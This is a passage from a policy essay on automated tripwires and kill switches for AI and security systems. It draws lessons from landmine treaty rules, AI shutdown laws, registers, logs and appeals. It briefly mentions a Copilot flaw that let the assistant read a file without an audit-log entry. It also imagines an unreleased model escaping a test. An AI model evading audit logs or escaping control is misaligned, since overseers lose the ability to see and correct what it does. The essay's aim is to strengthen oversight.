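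In the three-sensor design, the effect of a lost signal also depends on how the system counts it. If one sensor breaks and the system counts it as a vote to stop, either of the other two can cause a shutdown, as in the second row. If the system ignores the broken sensor, both of the others have to fire, as in the third row. For a model that hospitals use, I expect few designers would accept a hundredfold difference in either direction for long, so the sensor needs urgent repair.

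A low threshold is reasonable for pausing one agent at a safe point. When the decision is whether to shut down a model for every customer, crossing a low threshold should only alert a person, and an automatic shutdown should require different kinds of evidence to agree.

### Laws in force and proposals

Financial regulators required shutdown switches before AI regulators did. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so it can stop one without stopping the rest. The switch does not reverse completed trades, so the firm may be left holding shares it never wanted.

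Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for many systems. Article 93 also allows the Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

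In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader rule, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's later law, SB 53, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require a shutdown switch.

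US Senator John Kennedy tried in September 2026 to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but the attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection can block a bill under that procedure, so the failure is little indication of how much support the bill has.

Britain has had the most detailed debate. In May 2026 MPs proposed a clause that Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes as giving ministers the power to close data centres that host dangerous AI. Its text is in Sobel (2026), *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The clause is by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and eleven others signed it, including two Conservatives.

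It would not have created an automated tripwire, because a minister would decide. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause covers several of the choices discussed above:

- Ministers could shut down either a single AI system or a whole data centre.
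- Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and secure communications, and hold regular exercises.
- After a shutdown, a data centre could not resume until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another.
- The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

The clause has gaps. It does not require the minister to weigh the harm of the shutdown, although closing a data centre could cut off hospitals that had nothing to do with the emergency. The restart conditions make no separate provision for a false alarm. Operators would learn of their right to go to the High Court only if the government used its enforcement powers against them, not when it gave the original order. And the clause applies only to AI that is available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so an unreleased model that broke out of a test might fall outside it.

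In the Commons debate on the bill on 16 June, another MP warned that kill switches could fall into the wrong hands, saying that Norway and Denmark had discovered them in hundreds of imported Chinese buses (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Norwegian operator's tests had in fact found a remote connection for software updates, through which the manufacturer could in theory stop a bus. The MP's broader point still holds, because anyone who gains control of a shutdown system can use it as a weapon.

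In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea in September. Its reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere.

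That objection works against relying on a national switch to contain a model that threatens the whole world, but it is weak if the danger comes from an agent connected to a British power company, because disconnecting that agent would help wherever the model was running. The government seems to accept this in another context. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government proposal to let ministers order essential organisations to disable or stop using a supplier's goods or services on national security grounds, even if the supplier is abroad. The order would have to be proportionate. An AI model would presumably count as a service, but the procedure allows a reasonable period for compliance and looks too slow for an emergency that unfolds in minutes.

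On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, when Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote was eight days away.

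For now, British organisations have non-binding advice from the National Cyber Security Centre to be ready to "pull the plug" on an agent, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. An organisation that follows it will still have to work out what else would shut down with the agent.

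## Expiry dates, records, warnings and repair

An engineer can choose a good trigger and a mild response and still leave behind a tripwire that nobody remembers three years later. Armies have the same problem with minefields. Amended Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), makes each side in a war responsible for all the mines it has used and gives it duties that last until the mines are gone.

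### What an army owes after it lays a mine

Soldiers must record where a minefield is, measured from at least two reference points. They must also record the type and number of mines, the fuses, how long the mines last, when they were laid and whether any have anti-handling devices. The army must give effective warning of mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The mines must be removed without delay when the fighting ends.

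The Protocol requires anti-personnel mines laid by hand to expire by themselves unless the army fences and marks the area, has soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out, and clears it before leaving. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from guarding and clearing it until it returns. This exception is large because armies lay many of their mines where they expect an attack.

*CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also explains that whoever controls mined land must clear it. If an army retreats, its enemy or some later government becomes responsible for the mines. The army that laid them must still provide its records and some help with clearance, though it can withhold the records while either side has troops on the other's territory.

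### How the two expiry mechanisms combine

Nobody can reliably fence mines that aircraft or artillery have scattered, so the Protocol requires at least 90% of scattered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard. After 30 days, 1,000 have failed to self-destruct. By day 120 no more than 10 may still work, so the back-up has to disable 990 of those 1,000, or 99%. If 99% of the mines self-destructed, 100 would be left and the back-up would need to disable only 90.

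To self-destruct, a mine needs its timer to run and its charge to explode. Self-deactivation, the back-up, needs no signal or working timer because it happens when an essential component, usually the battery, runs out permanently. But the back-up is needed only in mines that have failed to self-destruct, and whatever damaged the first mechanism may have damaged the second. ICRC (2026) warns that weather, shifting soil and damage can keep a mine active for longer than its designers intended.

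The standard requires manufacturers to design and build mines to these limits, but it doesn't require anyone to count how many are still live on a real battlefield.

### The mines left in Kuwait

By 2002 the Pentagon was claiming far better results than the Protocol requires. It said that 99.99% of its self-destructing mines destroyed themselves on time, and that the back-up was even more reliable. It based this on 14 years of proving-ground tests, in which none of the nearly 67,000 mines tested stayed live.

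The General Accounting Office (GAO) compared the Pentagon's claimed dud rate with what happened after the 1991 Gulf War. At that rate, the 118,000 mines that American forces scattered should have left about 12 duds. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reports that CMS, a contractor Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, found 1,977 duds, about 165 times the number expected for the whole war.

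The Department of Defense called the data from the contractor, CMS, unreliable. CMS had reported 746 dud RAAM anti-tank mines, although American forces had fired only 432. The department also accused GAO of confusing mines with other unexploded munitions.

The RAAM figure is a flaw that GAO could not explain. But leaving out all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about 100 times the expected number. GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no figures of its own. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines had visited the clearance work in 1992 and thought it thorough. Kuwait paid CMS by the area cleared, so the company had no reason to exaggerate the number of duds.

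A 1998 Army field manual, which is harder for the Pentagon to dismiss, says that 2% to 5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. For 118,000 mines, that would be roughly 2,400 to 5,900 duds, which fits the contractor's count much better than 12 does.

The number of duds does not show how many could still have killed someone, because mines with flat batteries and mines that never armed also count as duds. In a later test of another American system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but GAO lists only one that could still have exploded. But former CMS staff said they had seen what they believed were American mines explode, with nobody near them, more than a year after the war. The duds in Kuwait are therefore strong evidence against the 99.99% claim and weaker evidence about the back-up.

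The proving-ground tests alone also could not establish a failure rate as low as the 6 in 1 million that Mercado quoted in 2020. That would require testing about 500,000 mines without a failure. The Pentagon could have multiplied the failure rates of the two mechanisms instead, but only by assuming that the mechanisms fail independently.

Record-keeping failed in the same war. According to an Army report that GAO cites, the Air Force flew more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines without recording or reporting them, and American ground troops later found themselves driving through those minefields.

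### The M85 in Lebanon

A similar gap between test results and battlefield performance appeared in southern Lebanon in 2006. The M85 is a bomblet that artillery shells scatter by the dozen. Unlike a mine, it is designed to explode when it lands, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct fuse should set it off seconds later. Its manufacturer and several armies that owned it expected fewer than 1% to fail.

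In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined places where Israel had fired M85 bomblets and estimated that about 10% had failed. The M85 had been the standard example of a bomblet safe enough to keep. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted the next year, prohibits it despite its self-destruct fuse.

Both cases show that a manufacturer's test result can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that people found this out only by going to the battlefield and counting. They don't prove that every self-destruct mechanism will perform this badly.

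### What clearance costs, and who pays

Deminers cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the land. Landmine Monitor uses a different counting method and reports a much larger area, but both figures fell from the year before, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

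Governments and donors spent $1.1 billion on mine action that year, or about $9,500 for each anti-personnel mine destroyed. The true cost per mine is lower because the money also pays for removing shells and bombs, teaching people to avoid them and helping survivors. A simple mine can cost only a few dollars to make.

The army that laid the mines rarely bears the burden of clearing them. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, each member has ten years to clear the mined areas it controls, whoever mined them. Until then, article 5, as reprinted by National Academies Press, requires it to keep those areas marked, monitored and fenced. Few countries finish in time. ICBL-CMC found that 26 of the 32 members with current deadlines had been clearing for 20 years or more.

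Affected countries paid $306 million towards this work in 2024, and foreign donors paid $761 million. A third of the donors' money went to Ukraine, so taxpayers in countries such as Germany are paying to remove mines that Russia laid.

Survivors get very little of donors' funding. The treaty requires help for them only from members "in a position to do so". In 2024, donors set aside $36.4 million for survivors, which was 5% of their funding and 23% less than in 2023. Two-thirds of that money went to four countries. Somebody who loses a leg at the age of ten will need new artificial legs for life, so a grant that ends after a year or two meets only a small part of the need.

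Relying on donors also makes demining fragile. *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (Ghosal, Cheang and Delgado, 2026) describes En Poy, a Cambodian who lost an arm and an eye to a mine while tending cattle and later joined a clearance group. A second explosion wounded him and killed three of his colleagues. He now teaches people to avoid mines, but he doesn't know how long his group's foreign funding will last, because donors are moving their money to newer wars.

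### A register of armed tripwires

A minefield record is a good model for a register of automated tripwires, because a stranger can use either one to learn what is there and how to remove it.

| Minefield record | Tripwire register |
|---|---|
| Location and perimeter | The systems, accounts and users it can affect |
| Type and number of mines | The response, and how many targets it can hit in an hour |
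| Type of fuse | The condition, the threshold and the version of any classifier |
| Date and time of laying | When someone armed it, and why |
| Life time | The date it expires |
| Anti-handling devices | Anything that stops an administrator from switching it off |
| Copy at a safe level of command | A copy on a system that the tripwire cannot shut down |

The register also needs a column naming each tripwire's owner, which the minefield record lacks. The Protocol makes a whole army responsible, which works poorly in a company, where the team that wrote a rule may no longer exist. If the owner leaves, the tripwire should go to a named successor the same day.

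PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, already requires them to review the rules on their firewalls and similar controls at least every six months, and to have an approved business reason for every service they let through. The review works only if the business knows which rules it has.

People browsing GitHub normally, without logging in, kept getting messages that they had made too many requests. In *When protections outlive their purpose* (2026), the company explained that its engineers had added emergency rules during past attacks and left them in place. The rules blocked only a few in every 100,000 requests, which is probably why nobody noticed sooner. Finding the rule responsible was hard because GitHub has several layers of defence, and its staff had to trace the blocked requests through the logs of each one.

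An intruder who reads the register learns what the company watches for and at what level, so few people should be able to read all of it. The register is also less informative about a classifier than about a fixed rule, because one entry may stand for thousands of patterns that nobody has written down.

### End dates

GitHub decided to treat emergency rules as temporary unless somebody deliberately makes them permanent. Similarly, every armed tripwire could have an end date, after which it only raises an alarm until its owner renews it. The owner should have to look at recent firings before renewing.

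The two mechanisms in a scattered mine suggest how to build this. A nightly cleanup program that disarms old rules is like a self-destruct timer, because if it fails, the rules stay armed. As a back-up, each tripwire can check its own end date before it responds, and do no more than raise an alarm if the date has passed or is missing. If the cleanup program missed 10% of old rules and the check failed in 1% of those, 1 in 1,000 would stay armed, the same proportion the Protocol allows for mines. Kuwait and Lebanon show why nobody should accept that figure without searching for expired rules that still block people.

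Disarming a rule can also break something. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to turn off a rule during an urgent security repair. Nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before, and doing so triggered an old bug that caused errors for about 25 minutes on websites that carried about 28% of the company's web traffic. Engineers who arm a tripwire should therefore also test switching it to alarm-only mode.

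The comparison with mines is weakest on expiry dates, because an expired mine can no longer hurt anyone, while an expired tripwire may let an attacker in. A mine is no longer needed once the war ends or soldiers stop using the path, but old computer attacks keep coming back. Machines infected with the Conficker worm were still scanning for new machines to infect many years after it appeared in 2008.

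Defences can also lapse by accident. A 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025 because Congress failed to renew it before a government shutdown. Companies went without that protection for about six weeks.

The size of the gap depends on how carefully owners renew. A company with 400 tripwires that each last 90 days has about 1,600 renewals a year. If owners forget 2% of them and somebody notices each lapse after three days, the company loses 96 tripwire-days out of 146,000. The gap is small on average, but it could be much larger if someone who owns fifty tripwires goes on leave, so reminders should also go to a deputy.

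Falling back to an alarm is a good compromise for slow threats, since a person can still respond, but it is almost useless against a traffic flood that lasts 35 seconds. A tripwire for floods should instead fall back to a mild automatic response, such as slowing traffic.

End dates should also depend on how much harm a false trigger would do. An emergency rule that blocks a whole country might expire after a few hours, and a rule that suspends accounts might expire after 90 days. A signature that quarantines one known virus can reasonably last for years, because it rarely affects anything else. Renewal shouldn't be automatic, because a rule could then stay in force without anyone reviewing it.

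### Notice to the people it may affect

The Protocol calls for minefield signs that are red or orange with a reflecting yellow border and carry the word "mines" in the local language. They should be close enough together that anyone approaching can see one. The signs mark the edge of the minefield without showing where each mine is.

The same approach works for many tripwires. A company can keep the threshold secret and still tell users in advance what kinds of activity may lead to a block, what the block will do and how to challenge it. When the tripwire fires, the company should send the affected person a message in plain language. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to say whether software made the decision.

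Warnings weaken a minefield less than they weaken an automated security system, because an enemy who reads a minefield sign still has to get across, while an attacker who reads why a request failed can reword it and try again within seconds. A company can reduce this problem by naming only the category of rule, and by telling staff that decoy passwords exist but not where they are. It shouldn't warn a suspected intruder before isolating a laptop, but it can phone the laptop's owner straight afterwards.

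Notice also has to reach people who never see the software. If a hospital's letters depend on an AI model that its supplier buys from someone else, telling the supplier does little to help the ward unless the contract requires the supplier to pass the message on.

### Logs that an outsider can follow

An outsider should be able to reconstruct what happened when a tripwire fired without relying on the memory of the team that runs it. The log must therefore record the triggering event, the rule version, the score and threshold, the time, the response, and who reversed it. The company must also keep the old classifier, because a retrained one may score the same request differently.

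The log is useful only if it is complete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, a security executive, revealed that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could summarise a file without recording in the audit log that it had opened it, if the user just asked it not to include a link. Microsoft fixed the fault but chose not to notify customers, so an organisation that had relied on those logs might never learn that entries were missing.

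In the agent fleet described earlier, the company could keep full details of the roughly 1,009 firings a day and of a small random sample of actions that the tripwire let through. Without the sample, the log would not help an investigator find missed threats. But detailed logs contain private conversations and business secrets, so the company needs to limit who can read them and delete them after a set period. The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months.

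Incident-reporting laws vary in whether they cover false triggers. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone. A developer needlessly shutting down a model would probably not count, even if a hospital had to cancel operations as a result.

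The EU's NIS2 directive, which applies to hospitals, power companies and other important organisations, is better in this respect. It defines an incident by its effect on systems and data, including their availability, so a serious outage counts even if the organisation's own defences caused it. The organisation must send a first warning within 24 hours. Legislators writing new AI rules should copy that definition, because otherwise regulators will hear about missed threats but learn very little about false triggers.

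### Appeals and repair

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned roughly one ban for every nine or ten appeals. Reviewing that many appeals takes a lot of work but is possible. At ten minutes each, about 2,200 appeals a day would take about 46 people working eight-hour shifts.

An appeal is useful only if the reviewer can get information that the tripwire did not have. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, reviewers often saw the same information that led to the wrong decision.

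Europeans can also take such disputes to independent bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 cases. Many of those were default rulings, made because the platform had not sent the disputed content. An appeal body therefore needs the power to decide without the company's cooperation, but the high overturn rate isn't evidence that platforms are usually wrong.

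How quickly a company reviews an appeal should depend on what the person loses while waiting. Somebody who has lost a spare account can wait a week, but a shop that takes all its orders through its account may need an answer the same day. If the company can't review the case that quickly, it could restore limited access in the meantime, though this would be unwise for an account that appears to be running a live attack. Attackers would file appeals too, so established accounts should get limited access first.

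Restoring a locked account does not undo a missed deadline or bring back a lost customer. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will treat software as a product. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data caused by defective software, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so a freelance programmer wrongly locked out by a tripwire for a month would probably get nothing.

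Businesses mostly depend on their contracts for compensation. Delta Air Lines says that CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 cost it more than $500 million. A judge in Georgia allowed most of its lawsuit to go ahead in May 2025, but CrowdStrike's lawyer expected any damages to be in the "single-digit millions".

A company could instead promise to compensate customers for wrongful suspensions. This would help customers and make the company count their losses when it decides how readily a tripwire should fire. If each wrongful suspension costs a customer $300 and the company has to pay it, that $300 becomes part of C, the cost of a false trigger. Armies do not have to pay such compensation for harm done by their mines.

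The promise would have to be limited, because a fixed payment would encourage people to set off the tripwire on purpose. Paying only for documented losses on long-standing accounts would prevent much of that fraud, but it would leave out newer customers who had suffered real harm.
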